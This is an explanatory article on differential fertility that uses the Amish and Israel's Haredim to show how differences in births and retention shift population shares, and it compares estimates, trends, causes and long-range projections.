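# Differential Fertility and Shifting Shares of Influence: The Amish, the Haredim and What Their Growth Teaches

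## How does a difference in births change a group's share of a population?

Differential fertility is a lasting difference in birth rates between groups in the same society. If one group has many more children than its neighbours, and most of those children stay in the group as adults, its share of the population rises with each generation. Given enough time, the group can become the majority without a war, a conversion campaign or anyone deciding that it should.

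Such a change interested writers on the long-run future because it could pass influence from one set of values to another without anyone choosing it. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher, described how early farmers displaced hunter-gatherers through faster population growth and worried that something similar could happen again. In *Why might the future be good* (2013), Paul Christiano asked whether natural selection favours self-interest and judged the usual picture of a slide into cutthroat competition "essentially mistaken".

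Influence here means the ability to shape what a society does, now or later, through votes, offices, wealth, institutions or force. A group's total influence is its number of members times its influence per member, so its membership can grow faster than its influence if influence per member falls.

### The Amish and the Haredim

A high-fertility group has a birth rate that stays far above that of the society around it. It is insular if it also limits its members' contact with outsiders. The clearest examples today are the Amish of North America and the Haredim of Israel.

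The Amish are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise believers as adults. Their ancestors came to North America from German-speaking Europe, mostly in the eighteenth century. Most Amish still speak a German dialect at home, dress plainly, travel by horse and buggy and end formal schooling at about fourteen. According to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), there were about 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, living in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces. Almost 60% lived in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. The estimate includes all Amish groups that use horse-drawn transport but not related groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. Amish families live in rural settlements among non-Amish neighbours, and each congregation, called a church district, has roughly 20 to 40 households.

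The Haredim, whom English speakers often call ultra-Orthodox Jews, keep Jewish religious law strictly and place the study of Torah at the centre of life. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count about 1.45 million of them, 14.3% of Israel's population. Most live in cities, with about 38% in Jerusalem and Bnei Brak, a city beside Tel Aviv, and another quarter in satellite cities such as Beit Shemesh and Modi'in Illit. Their children attend separate schools, where only 16% of boys take any of the state's matriculation exams, compared with 86% in the state and state-religious schools. Many men continue in full-time religious study after they marry, and few serve in the army. The Haredim keep less distance from modern technology than the Amish do, and 69% use the internet, compared with 94% of other Israeli Jews. Population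 estimates differ because no baptism or membership roll determines who is Haredi. The estimate in the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report* (2026) is about 1.31 million, or 12.9% of the country.

### Births, retention and growth per generation

The standard measure of births is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through the current birth rates of every age. The United Nations' *Total fertility rate* calculates it by adding up the yearly birth rates of the age groups and multiplying the sum by the number of years in each group. Suppose women in the seven five-year groups from 15–19 to 45–49 have an average of 0.02, 0.08, 0.11, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 births a year. These rates sum to 0.37, which multiplied by five gives 1.85 children per woman. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research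 organisation, stresses that this woman is hypothetical. No real woman passes through every age in a single year, and the rate can fall temporarily because women are having their children later.

Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which a population without migration replaces itself. In rich countries it is about 2.1. The United Nations' *The impact of population momentum on future population growth* (2017) explains that mothers bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 children to have 100 daughters, and slightly more to make up for girls who die before having children. Replacement level is higher where more children die or where parents have an unusually large proportion of sons. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at about 2.20 for the world as a whole and estimate that the world's actual rate in 2026 is no higher than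 2.19, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They acknowledge that the difference is well within measurement error.

A group inside a larger society can also lose members because they leave, not only because they die. Retention is the share of children raised in a group who remain in it as adults. Those who leave are called leavers, and many sources call their leaving "defection". Baptism gives researchers a clear point at which to measure retention among the Amish, which Elizabethtown College defines as the share of Amish children who join the church as young adults. The Haredim have no such point, so researchers depend largely on how adults describe their upbringing and present way of life.

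Births and retention together give the growth of a group from one generation to the next:

growth per generation ≈ (children per woman / 2) × retention

The calculation divides by two because it takes two children to replace two parents. A result of 1 means the next generation is as large as the last, and 2 means it is twice as large. A group with six children per woman that keeps 80% of them multiplies by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 each generation. At that birth rate, it could lose two of every three children and still hold its numbers. A group with 2.1 children per woman starts to shrink once more than about one child in twenty leaves.

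The formula ignores deaths before adulthood and assumes that half of all babies are girls. Demographers also use stricter measures that count only daughters. The gross reproduction rate, as the United Nations defines it, is the number of daughters a woman would bear if no woman died during the childbearing years. The net reproduction rate allows for those deaths. If 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, six children include 2.93 daughters on average, while the formula assumes 3. This error of about 2% is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of retention.

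A population's annual growth rate is the natural logarithm of its growth factor per generation, divided by the length of a generation, which is roughly the average age of mothers when they give birth. A group that multiplies by 2.4 each generation grows 3.2% a year if mothers are 27 on average, and 2.7% a year if they are 32. Early marriage therefore speeds up growth even where family size stays the same. According to Cahaner and Malach, Haredi women marry at around 22 and have their first child at 23.5, on average.

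### From growth to share

A group's share of a population can grow even while its numbers shrink. Suppose a country has a minority of 100,000 people that shrinks by 0.5% a year, while the other 900,000 people shrink in number by 1.5% a year. After a century, the minority has fallen to about 61,000 and the rest to about 200,000, so the minority's share has risen from 10% to about 23%. A group can also grow and lose share, as when it grows by 1% a year in a society growing by 2%. The change in share depends on the growth gap, which is the group's annual growth rate minus that of the rest of the population, in percentage points. Low birth rates in the rest of the population widen this gap, just as high birth rates in the group do. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that more than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 births per woman and that the populations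 of 63 countries and areas have already peaked.

The exact relation is simplest in terms of odds. If s is the group's share of the population, its odds are s/(1−s), the number of members for each person outside. A share of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one member to four others. If the group grows at a steady rate a and the rest at a steady rate b, then after t years the group has multiplied by e^(a×t) and the rest by e^(b×t). Dividing one by the other leaves only the difference between the rates:

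odds after t years = odds today × e^(growth gap × t)

Suppose a minority starts at 1% of a population, so its odds are 1 to 99. It reaches half the population when its odds are 1 to 1, which means the odds must multiply by 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so with a growth gap of two percentage points a year, this takes 4.6/0.02, or about 230 years. With a gap of three points, it takes about 153 years.

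| Years from the start | Share with a 2-point gap | Share with a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 16.9% |
| 150 | 16.9% | 47.6% |
| 200 | 35.5% | 80.3% |
| 250 | 60.0% | 94.8% |

Gaps of this size do not require extremely large families. Suppose women in the minority have five children each, 80% of those children stay in the group, and a generation lasts 28 years. The minority then doubles each generation, growing by about 2.5% a year. If everybody else has 1.7 children per woman and a generation of 30 years, they shrink by about 0.5% a year, so the gap in growth rates is about three percentage points. If the minority's births fell to 3.75 per woman, still far above those of its neighbours, the gap would be about two points.

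With the two-point gap, most people would not notice the change for several generations. Someone born at the start who lived to 80 would see the minority grow from 1% to just under 5% of the population. The odds double every 35 years throughout, but the first doubling raises the minority's share from 1% to 2%, while the one that ends in parity raises it from a third to a half. The yearly gain in share is the gap times s times (1−s), where s is the minority's share, so it is largest when s is a half. At 1% the hypothetical minority gains a fiftieth of a percentage point a year; at 50% it gains half a point, 25 times as much. Past 50% the gain shrinks again because outsiders make up less and less of the population. The same arithmetic applies to anything that compounds at different rates, including wealth.

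In the formula, an error in the growth gap matters much more than an error in the starting share. The two estimates of the Haredi share of Israel's population, 12.9% and 14.3%, are only about four years of growth apart at an illustrative gap of three points. But the invented minority takes some 77 years longer to become a majority if the gap is two points instead of three, and it never does if the gap closes first. Long-range projections therefore depend mostly on how long the gap is assumed to last.

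There are other reasons to treat the figures of 230 and 153 years only as arithmetic. The calculation leaves out migration, which could increase either group. It also holds the gap constant, even though people who leave the minority join the rest of the population. When the minority is 1% of the population, too few people leave to matter, but a large minority loses enough people to replenish the majority, and its share may then stop growing well short of 100%.

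### Why a young group keeps growing

A population can keep growing even after its birth rate has fallen a long way, because the number of births in a year depends both on how many children each woman has and on how many women are of an age to have them. Demographers call this effect population momentum. Our World in Data's *Population momentum* (2019) illustrates it with the world's population, which kept rising even as births per woman halved in fifty years.

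A group can keep growing after its birth rate falls to replacement level, the rate at which each generation has just enough children to replace itself. Suppose a group has 100 grandparents, 200 parents and 400 children, 700 people in all, because each generation has been twice the size of the one before. Births then drop suddenly to replacement level. A generation later, the original grandparents have died, the 200 parents have become grandparents, and the 400 children have grown up and had 400 children of their own, so the group has 1,000 members. After one more generation, there are 400 people in each of the three generations, and the group stops growing at 1,200, which is 71% larger than when its birth rate reached replacement.

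The United Nations ran the same exercise for the whole world, immediately setting fertility in every country to replacement, holding death rates constant and removing migration. In that projection, world population still grew from about 7.4 billion in 2015 to 8.9 billion in 2050 before levelling off at around 9 billion. Momentum can also shrink a population. Japan has had low birth rates for so long that it has relatively few women of childbearing age, so its population would keep falling for several decades even if births returned immediately and permanently to 2.1 per woman.

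The higher a group's present birth rate, the smaller the share of its growth that comes from momentum. In Niger, with 7.4 births per woman in the same study, age structure explains only a small part of the growth projected to 2050, and high fertility explains most of it. In Indonesia, with about 2.5, age structure explains most of the growth. The Haredim are closer to Niger. Cahaner and Malach report 6.5 births per woman in 2021–2023, down from 7.5 in 2003–2005, against 2.2 among other Jewish women in Israel. Most Haredi growth today therefore probably comes from large families. But 57% of Haredim are under 20, compared with 31% of all Israelis, so a steep fall in the birth rate would take decades to show fully in their numbers.

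A group's share can therefore keep rising after its birth rate has fallen to match everyone else's. If the invented group of 700 lives in a society with 6,300 other people, who are spread evenly over three generations and exactly replace themselves, it makes up 10% of the total when its birth rate drops to the same level as theirs. Two generations later it has 1,200 members and the others still number 6,300, so its share is 16%, although women inside and outside the group have had equally many children since the drop.

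## How fast are the Amish growing, and what drives it?

Writers on the Amish usually say that their numbers double every 20 years. The figure comes from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies, a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania that estimates the Amish population of the United States and Canada each year. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) gives 410,955 people, up from 177,910 in 2000. That is growth of 3.4% a year, or a doubling in just under 21 years. Growth was a little faster over a longer period, as the Young Center's *Population Growth* counts 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, a doubling about every 19 years.

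The latest estimates point to slower growth. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2024* (2024) reported 16,620 more people than a year earlier, a rise of 4.3%. Since then the Amish have added only about 10,000 people a year, or 2.5%, a rate that would double the population in 28 years. Yet the number of districts rose by 5.5% between 2025 and 2026. In the table, growth is the yearly average since the row above.

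| June | People | Districts | People per district | Growth in people | Growth in districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 177,910 | 1,335 | 133 | | |
| 2017 | 318,390 | 2,363 | 135 | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 384,290 | 2,914 | 132 | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 400,910 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 410,955 | 3,114 | 132 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 421,200 | 3,285 | 128 | 2.5% | 5.5% |

### Counting congregations

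Nobody takes a census of the Amish. Edsel Burdge Jr. compiled the figures in the Young Center's *Amish Population, 2025* (2025) in cooperation with Joseph Donnermeyer, a rural sociologist at Ohio State University. They use letters in Amish newspapers, settlement directories, local informants and an Amish almanac that lists ministers. These sources are much more reliable for the number of districts than for the number of people in each, so the Center has estimated the population by multiplying the number of districts by an average size. *Amish Population Change 1992-2013, 21-Year Summary* (2013) explains that this average varies by state and puts it at 137 people nationally.

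Average district size varies widely between settlements. In the Young Center's *Twelve Largest Amish Settlements, 2026* (2026), it is about 117 people around Holmes County, Ohio, 151 around Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, and 240 at Heuvelton, New York.

Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026), a commentary on the new figures, notes that counting only horse-and-buggy Amish also excludes Old Order Mennonites, who live similarly. Lancaster County has seen several church splits in recent years, some led by progressives. If one of the new factions took up cars, its members would drop out of the total even if they stayed in place and kept having large families.

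Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, criticised the use of districts to measure growth. When a congregation divides, one district becomes two, but the number of people stays the same, and each half may need many years to grow back to the original size. He instead used the household counts that local correspondents of *The Diary*, an Amish monthly, report for their settlements at the end of each year. He compared 673 pairs of consecutive reports, each pair from one settlement, between 2009 and 2014 and found a doubling time of 20.5 years.

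His method has its own bias, as he acknowledged. Shrinking settlements are probably less likely to send in statistics, which would make growth look too fast. Later figures suggest that the error was small. At a doubling time of 20.5 years, the estimated 250,771 Amish of 2010 would have grown to about 403,000 by 2024 and 431,000 by 2026. The Young Center's estimates were about 0.4% lower than that in 2024 and 2% lower in 2026. Donnermeyer helps produce those estimates, so this check is only partly independent.

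### Has growth slowed?

Between 2023 and 2025 the average district stayed at 132 people, so the population and the number of districts grew at the same rate. In 2026 the average fell to 128. If it had stayed at 132, the Center would have estimated about 433,500 people and growth of 5.5%. The low growth figure for 2026 therefore depends on the smaller average, since the Amish founded more districts that year than in either of the previous two.

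Part of the fall in average district size comes from new settlements, which may be just a handful of families who form a district by themselves. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, up from nine the year before. The Young Center's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* (2026) lists 20 people each for the settlements that began in 2025 at Clanton, Alabama, and Toponas, Colorado. According to Amish America, at least three of the 43 seem to date from an earlier year and to have reached the list late.

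The two largest settlements account for much of the rest. Lancaster gained 34 districts but only 810 people, and Holmes County gained ten districts while its estimated population fell by 265. If the other new settlements are about as small as Clanton, they and the two largest settlements account for roughly four-fifths of the gap between 433,500 and 421,200.

That arithmetic shows where the mismatch is, but not what caused it. The Lancaster splits may have spread the same families over more congregations. The Center may also have revised its averages, as Amish America says it did for Lancaster in the past. Families may be leaving Holmes County for other settlements, which would not lower the total if the Center counts them where they arrive. Real growth may have slowed too, but births and departures could hardly have cut the number of people added from 16,620 to 10,045 in one year, so some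 of the drop must come from the counting.

Growth rates for single years are unreliable even in Donnermeyer's household counts, which grew 2.8% in one year and 3.9% in the next. Growth averaged 3.1% over the three years from 2023 to 2026, close to the 3.2% of the six years before. Two years at 2.5% are too few to show that the doubling time is now 28 years. The series better supports a milder slowdown, from about 3.5% a year before 2017 to 3.2% since, which would make the current doubling time about 22 years.

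### Rebuilding the rate from births

Births and retention give another way to check the growth rate. Elizabethtown College attributes the growth to families averaging five or more children and to retention of at least 85%. With 5.5 children per family, 85% retention and 25 years between generations, the Amish population multiplies by 2.34 each generation, or grows 3.4% a year. With five children, the rate is 3.0% a year.

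A 25-year generation is probably too short for the Amish. Amish women start having children early, but many continue into their late thirties, which raises the average age of mothers. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) provides the best evidence, measuring births with two separate sources. Its counts of births by age imply that the average mother is about 30. With a 30-year generation and 85% retention, 6.1 children per woman give growth of 3.2% a year, which matches the estimates since 2017. Five children give 2.5%, which matches the last two years.

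So it matters a great deal whether Amish women have five children or six, and the evidence for six is better. Two sources both gave a total fertility rate of just over six for the first two decades of this century. One was the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau questions a large sample of Americans every year. It does not ask about religion, but it does ask which language people speak at home, and most speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of the Amish, are Amish. Some speakers, however, have left the Amish or never belonged to them. The other source, a database of 54,731 households built from 71 directories that Amish communities print for their own use, avoids that problem but misses perhaps a tenth of the Amish, including many of the strictest churches.

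Other sources of growth are tiny. In an interview with Penn State, Cory Anderson, a demographer and co-author of that study, said he had found only 154 outsiders who joined the Amish over the past 70 or 80 years. He estimates Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, somewhat above the American average, so mortality does little to slow growth.

### Why Amish women have so many children

Nearly all Amish births happen within marriage. In the directories, 0.4% of births were to unmarried women, compared with 35.3% for all American women in the survey. High fertility therefore depends first on early and almost universal marriage. Colyer, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reviving the Demographic Study of the Amish*, reviewed decades of studies of single settlements and found that couples married at a little over 21 and more than half had their first child within a year. Later births came about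 20 months apart, and mothers had their last child at 37 on average. Only about 3% of couples had no children.

Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, describe marriage and the birth of a first child as the steps that earn Amish adults respect in their community, with no equivalent for single or childless people. Sermons recommend large families, and the Amish take the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply" literally.

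Church rules against contraception also contribute to growth, though not all couples follow them. According to Colyer and colleagues, churches generally prohibit birth control, and some communities discourage even the rhythm method. In other communities, some couples use birth control, especially after many births or a dangerous one. An Old Order bishop told two of these researchers that families in his district were having fewer children. When they asked why, he said, "Well, we listen to our doctors."

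Stone and colleagues looked for signs of birth control using Coale and Trussell's *m*, an index that compares how steeply births fall as wives grow older with the decline in populations where couples do not try to stop having children. Values near zero mean no sign of deliberate limits, and values from one to four mean clear signs. Amish wives in general showed modest signs of control, far weaker than those of other American wives, and Pennsylvania Dutch speakers who lived on farms without telephones showed none.

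Living on a farm and having no telephone are signs of a stricter household. Many Amish churches restrict telephones, so a home without one probably belongs to a more conservative group. The study's raw counts work out to about 6.2 births per woman for all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers, 6.6 for speakers of any Germanic language in homes without a telephone and 7.7 for Pennsylvania Dutch speakers on farms without a telephone. The gaps are wider within marriage. A woman married throughout her childbearing years would have 4.1 births at general American rates, 8.4 at the rates of all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers and 11.2 at those of the farm group. The figures for the farm group are rough because it included only about 1,600 women in over two decades of surveys.

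The comparison cannot show whether farm work itself leads to more births, because the families who keep farming may be the ones most attached to Amish tradition. But farming offers a practical reason for large families. Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980), in *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, described Lancaster farms that used few machines and needed many workers, so couples with too few children had to hire nieces and nephews. Earlier studies in Colyer and colleagues' review also found more births in farming households, mainly in the later years of marriage, when other couples may already have stopped having children.

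Church discipline maintains these habits. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a set of rules for dress, technology and conduct, and members who seriously break them may be shunned. Ordained men, whom the church expects to lead orderly families, have more children than other members. Shetler and Anderson used data on 5,706 households in Holmes County to test whether the example of ordained men also affects their neighbours. Living near an ordained household was associated with more births only among older couples in strict churches and younger couples in lenient ones. The evidence for a neighbour effect is patchy, and because the data come from a single point in time, they cannot separate neighbours' influence from families' choice of where to live.

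*Amish Population Pyramids* compared three Amish groups in Holmes County in 2010. The Old Order and the stricter Andy Weaver group had the wide base of children that comes with rapid growth, while the more lenient New Order had an age structure close to that of a population that isn't growing. If these differences continue, the stricter churches will make up a growing share of the Amish, which would tend to keep the average birth rate up.

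### How far have births fallen?

Completed Amish families averaged between 6.3 and 7.8 births in the twentieth-century studies that Colyer and colleagues reviewed. In *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), Lyman Stone reported more than seven children per woman in Geauga County, Ohio, for women born in the first half of the century, and fewer for those born after the war. The present figure of 6.1 is about one child lower, but it includes women who never marry, while most of the older figures cover only married couples. Anderson's estimate for married women today is 7.2, well within the old range.

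Fertility has fallen in some settlements. Wasao, Anderson and Mpody (2021), in *The persistently high fertility of a North American population*, repeated an older study of a large Ohio settlement and found that the average number of births per woman, including women still having children, fell from 5.3 in 1988 to 4.85 in 2015. They connected the fall with the decline of farming and the spread of less strict churches. Colyer and colleagues found a larger drop in Holmes County, from a median of six children in 1996 to four in 2010, but their data came from computer-read directories that still contained many errors.

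Stone suggested in 2018 that the economy caused the ups and downs. Amish births in Geauga had moved with American births generally, and since the Amish had not changed their rules on contraception, he reasoned that businesses selling to outsiders must link the two. This assumes that Amish practice stayed as constant as the rules, which the bishop's remark and the signs of birth control make doubtful. The trend also differed between groups in the 2025 study. Births among all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose until 2005–2009 and then declined, whereas births in the phoneless Germanic-speaking group were higher in 2020–2021 than in 2000–2004.

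### Land, work and new settlements

Amish parents try to set their children up on farms, and large families make this harder each generation. Ericksen and colleagues describe the ideal Lancaster farm as smaller than fifty acres. The county's church districts grew from three in 1843 to 48 in 1973, and Amish demand and outside uses such as light industry and tourism had pushed up land prices. By about 1980, roughly half of the Amish men there did not farm.

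Scarce land has reduced births in other farming societies. Ericksen and colleagues cite colonial Andover, Massachusetts, where the second generation married later than the first because fathers were slow to give their sons farms. They found neither later marriage nor smaller families among the Lancaster Amish. Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that Donnermeyer later reached a similar conclusion, that the share of men who farm declined steadily without the drop in family size that usually follows. The Ohio evidence suggests that leaving farming does reduce births, so the effect may differ between settlements.

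The Amish have relieved the pressure on land in two ways. The first is by taking up work other than farming. In WYSU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy*, Steven Nolt, the director of the Young Center, dates this shift to the 1980s, when land became expensive and small farms less profitable. Many families turned to metalworking or wood products, and in many places only a minority now farm. Workshops need little land and can keep fathers near home. Among the Pennsylvania Dutch speakers in the 2025 study, 37% lived on farms.

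The other adjustment is migration. Nolt explains that five to seven households may move together to a district with cheaper land, and others join them over the years. Most such settlements survive, though ten dissolved in the year to June 2024. Some families move to escape a church dispute rather than high prices. In Donnermeyer's household counts, settlements founded in this century grew by 9.2% a year and those founded before 1980 by 2.0%, largely because families were moving from old settlements to new ones. The growth rate of a single settlement could therefore be very different from that of the Amish as a whole.

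The Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) shows that the number of Amish settlements in the United States rose from 508 to 704 in those nine years. Missouri gained 27 and Wisconsin 19, while West Virginia went from three to 14. Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, the old Amish heartland, gained only 34 settlements between them but more than half of the new districts, or congregations.

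### When would the Amish be a majority?

The Census Bureau put the US population at about 342 million in mid-2025. Roughly 7,000 of the 421,200 Amish live in Canada, which leaves about 414,000 in the United States, or 0.12% of the population. In the table, the number of other Americans stays constant and the Amish grow either at their average rate since 2000 or at the rate of the last two years.

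| Milestone | At 3.4% a year | At 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One million Amish in North America | 2052 | 2061 |
| 1% of the US population | 2089 | 2112 |
| 50% of the US population | 2227 | 2298 |

The earlier date for one million Amish is close to Shetler and Anderson's forecast of nearly that many by 2050, unless large groups break away. An Amish majority is at least two centuries off, which agrees with Stone's rough estimate from 2018. If the number of other Americans grew by 0.5% a year, the dates for a majority would be later, at about 2262 and 2367.

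The forecast for 2050 is much more reliable than any date for a majority, because about half of the Amish are under 20 and many of the parents of the next 25 years are already alive. A majority would require the same family size and retention for six or seven more generations. To make up half of the population, the Amish would have to number about 341 million, or some 66 million households of the size found in Geauga County. Dividing all the land in the United States among them, including deserts and Alaska, would give each household about 35 acres and leave none for anyone else. Almost all Amish would therefore have to earn a living outside farming, and the households that still farm have the most children today.

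## How fast are the Haredim growing, and where do projections put them?

Haredi women in Israel have about as many children as Amish women in the United States, but the Haredim already make up one Israeli in seven or eight, while the Amish make up about one American in 800. The same growth that would take two centuries to make the Amish a majority could therefore change the make-up of Israel within the lifetime of people alive today.

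The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, estimates that there are 1.45 million Haredim, or 14.3% of Israelis. Its 2025 report, by Cahaner and Malach, puts the number at 750,000 in 2009, which means growth of 4.1% a year, against 1.6% for everyone else. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy, gives a newer estimate of 1.31 million, or 12.9%, and puts growth at 3.45% a year.

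Both reports describe a very young population, and its youth makes some further gain in share almost certain. In Regev and Miletzky's figures, children under five are 17.5% of Haredim but 7.7% of other Jews. Haredim are therefore about 31% of Jewish children under five, though they are 16% of Israel's Jews. Fewer than 4% of Haredim are 65 or older, so deaths barely slow the growth. Cahaner and Malach report a similar share in education, with Haredi schools teaching 27% of all pupils in the Hebrew-language system.

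### Who counts as Haredi?

There is no membership roll of Haredim, so Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics (CBS) relies on its Social Survey, in which adults describe how religious they are. In *Haredim in Israel 2050*, a Hebrew-language study for the Israel Democracy Institute, Malach, Yakir and Kenneth Portal (2026) instead linked the population register to school records and counted people as Haredi if more than half of their family had attended a secondary school under Haredi supervision. Regev and Miletzky also start from government records, but their algorithm combines schooling with place of residence and other clues, and it also sorts Haredim into religious streams.

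Each method misclassifies some people. Someone who grew up secular and became Haredi at 25 will say so in a survey, but a rule based on schooling may miss that person. Someone who has drifted away from Haredi life may still count as Haredi under the family rule if most of their siblings went to Haredi schools.

The choice of method explains most of the disagreement about the present total. Malach and colleagues' school-based series puts the Haredi share at 11.5% in 2020 and projects 14.5% for 2030. If the share grows at a constant rate between those dates, it reaches 12.9% in 2025, which matches Regev and Miletzky's figure. The two groups disagree about much else, but both used records, and the survey gives a share more than a percentage point higher.

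Malach and colleagues consider the records more accurate and think the CBS tends to overstate the number of Haredim. The 1.45 million may not be a fresh count either. It almost exactly matches the 2025 value in the CBS population forecast that Cahaner and Malach print, which uses data for 2015. About 1.3 million is the better estimate for now, although two methods that rely on schooling could share an error.

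School enrolment is another check that does not depend on how adults describe themselves. Cahaner and Malach report that the Haredi school system has been growing by 3.7% a year, compared with 4.2% for the Haredi population as a whole. Enrolment is only a rough guide to births because families also move between school systems, but its growth rate is closer to the lower estimates of Haredi growth.

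### Half a century of rising births, then a fall

Regev and Miletzky estimate that Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003. They link the rise to the "society of learners", the way of life in which men study Torah full-time, and to the growing religious prestige of large families. The rate then fell to 6.2 in 2020, the lowest since the late 1970s, and was still 6.2 in 2023. The earliest figures are probably the roughest, because the method depends heavily on schools that have operated in the past decade.

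The average combines three main streams that differ widely. Litvaks and Hasidim both have roots in Eastern Europe. Litvaks put Torah study first and share a single communal hierarchy, while Hasidim belong to separate courts, each led by a rebbe. Sephardi Haredim come from North African and Middle Eastern families. The table does not list a separate birth rate for Chabad, a Hasidic movement with about 52,000 members in Israel.

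| Stream | Members, 2025 | Births per woman, 1955 | Highest since 1980 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 450,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 (2000) | 6.6 |
| Sephardi | 424,000 | 7.0 | 6.9 (2003) | 5.3 |
| Hasidic, without Chabad | 384,000 | 4.0 | 7.8 (2003) | 7.0 |
| All Haredim | 1,310,000 | 4.8 | 7.3 (2003) | 6.2 |

Births fell by about 0.8 per woman among Litvaks and Hasidim, and by 1.6 among Sephardi Haredim. Sephardim are about a third of the Haredi population, so they account for roughly half of the overall decline. If the streams keep their present birth rates, Hasidim and Litvaks will become a larger share of the Haredim and raise the average again, as the stricter churches may do among the Amish.

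Cahaner and Malach report higher birth rates, 7.5 for 2003–2005 and 6.5 for 2021–2023. The difference in dates cannot explain the gap, because Regev and Miletzky found the same 6.2 at the start and end of 2020–2023. The gap must come from how each source decides which mothers are Haredi. Regev and Miletzky count fewer Haredim but find a lower birth rate. Families on the edge of Haredi society probably have fewer children, so leaving them out would probably raise the rate. The two methods therefore probably disagree about which families are Haredi, not just how many.

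Revisions also change the figure slightly. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, which covers the previous edition of the same institute's report, gave 6.1 births per woman.

The two sources agree much more closely on the trend, with births falling 13% from the peak in one and 15% in the other. Cahaner and Malach also write that fertility has not changed substantially over the past decade. This is consistent with the forty-year low, because Regev and Miletzky's figures for individual towns show a steep fall after the early 2000s and then a levelling off in the past ten years. A fertility rate of 6.5 rather than 6.2 raises population growth by about 0.16 percentage points a year, which would add only about one point to the Haredi share by 2065.

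### Why did births fall?

Regev and Miletzky suggest several causes: cuts in child allowances, housing prices and the cost of living, women's work and education, and a growing awareness of women's physical and mental health. They present these as possibilities and do not estimate how much each contributed. The timing and the differences between groups help narrow down the likely causes.

The cut in child allowances fits the timing best. The government cut the payments sharply in its economic plan for 2003, and births began to fall in 2004. Malach and colleagues describe the cut as a powerful push into work for the Haredim. According to Cahaner and Malach, about a third of Haredi men and just over half of Haredi women had jobs in 2002, compared with 54% and 81% now. Smaller payments made each child more expensive, and jobs left parents with less time. But births kept falling for over a decade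 after that single cut, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

Housing is a plausible cause of the fall in fertility because Haredi parents usually help each child buy a flat around the time of the wedding, so higher prices make each child more expensive. But the sharpest squeeze on housing came too late to explain the fall. Home ownership among Haredi households dropped from 69% to 66% in 2022–2023, and the average monthly mortgage payment rose by 14% in a year, while births per woman stayed at 6.2. Any effect of this squeeze on fertility would appear in later years.

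Differences between towns give some support to the housing explanation. In Beitar Illit, a Haredi city that has run out of building land, fertility fell from almost nine births per woman in the early 2000s to 6.4 in 2023. In Beit Shemesh, where builders are still putting up homes, it fell from about the same level to 7.0 over the same period. But young couples move to where they can find flats and have most of their children in the years after they arrive, so some of the difference between the two cities is probably due to who moved.

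The same problem affects the evidence on women's work. Many young Haredim in Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, have jobs and degrees. Haredi women there have 4.4 children on average, compared with 7.1 in Modi'in Illit, a mainly Litvak city. Work and study may lead women to have fewer children, but women who want fewer children may also find it easier to work and may prefer to live in Petah Tikva.

It is also unclear how far education has changed. Regev and Miletzky find that 16% of Haredi women have a degree, and almost 19% of those aged 30 to 34. Malach and colleagues give 38% for women aged 35 to 44. The gap is so large that the sources probably differ in how they count qualifications as well as in whom they count as Haredi.

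Haredim also seem to be marrying later. The share of 18-to-24-year-olds who are married fell from 46% in 2014 to about 35% in 2024, and Regev and Miletzky think one reason is that better jobs require training. If couples are only delaying births, part of the decline in fertility could reverse. But Cahaner and Malach found no substantial change in the age at which Haredi women have their first child, which suggests that the delay in marriage is short or mainly affects men.

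The evidence for a change in attitudes to health is the weakest, because the demographic figures don't measure those attitudes. Such a change might help explain why couples stop at six children when their parents had eight, but money might also help explain it.

None of these causes obviously explains why births fell twice as far among Sephardim as among the other streams, since all of them faced similar flat prices and received similar allowances. Sephardi Haredim may follow the wider society more closely than Litvaks and Hasidim do. Their births also fell in the 1970s, to 4.9 per woman, in step with those of other Jews from the Middle East and North Africa, and rose again from the 1980s as a separate Sephardi Haredi identity grew stronger.

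### Births among other Israelis

The Haredi share would grow much faster if other Israelis had as few children as people in most rich countries. According to Regev and Miletzky, non-Haredi Jewish women averaged 2.4 children in 1955 and 2.3 in 2023, with a high of 3 in 1971 and a low of 2 around the turn of the century. Sapir's *Faith and Fertility in Israel* puts fertility at about 1.5 children per woman in the European Union, slightly under two in the United States and less than one in South Korea.

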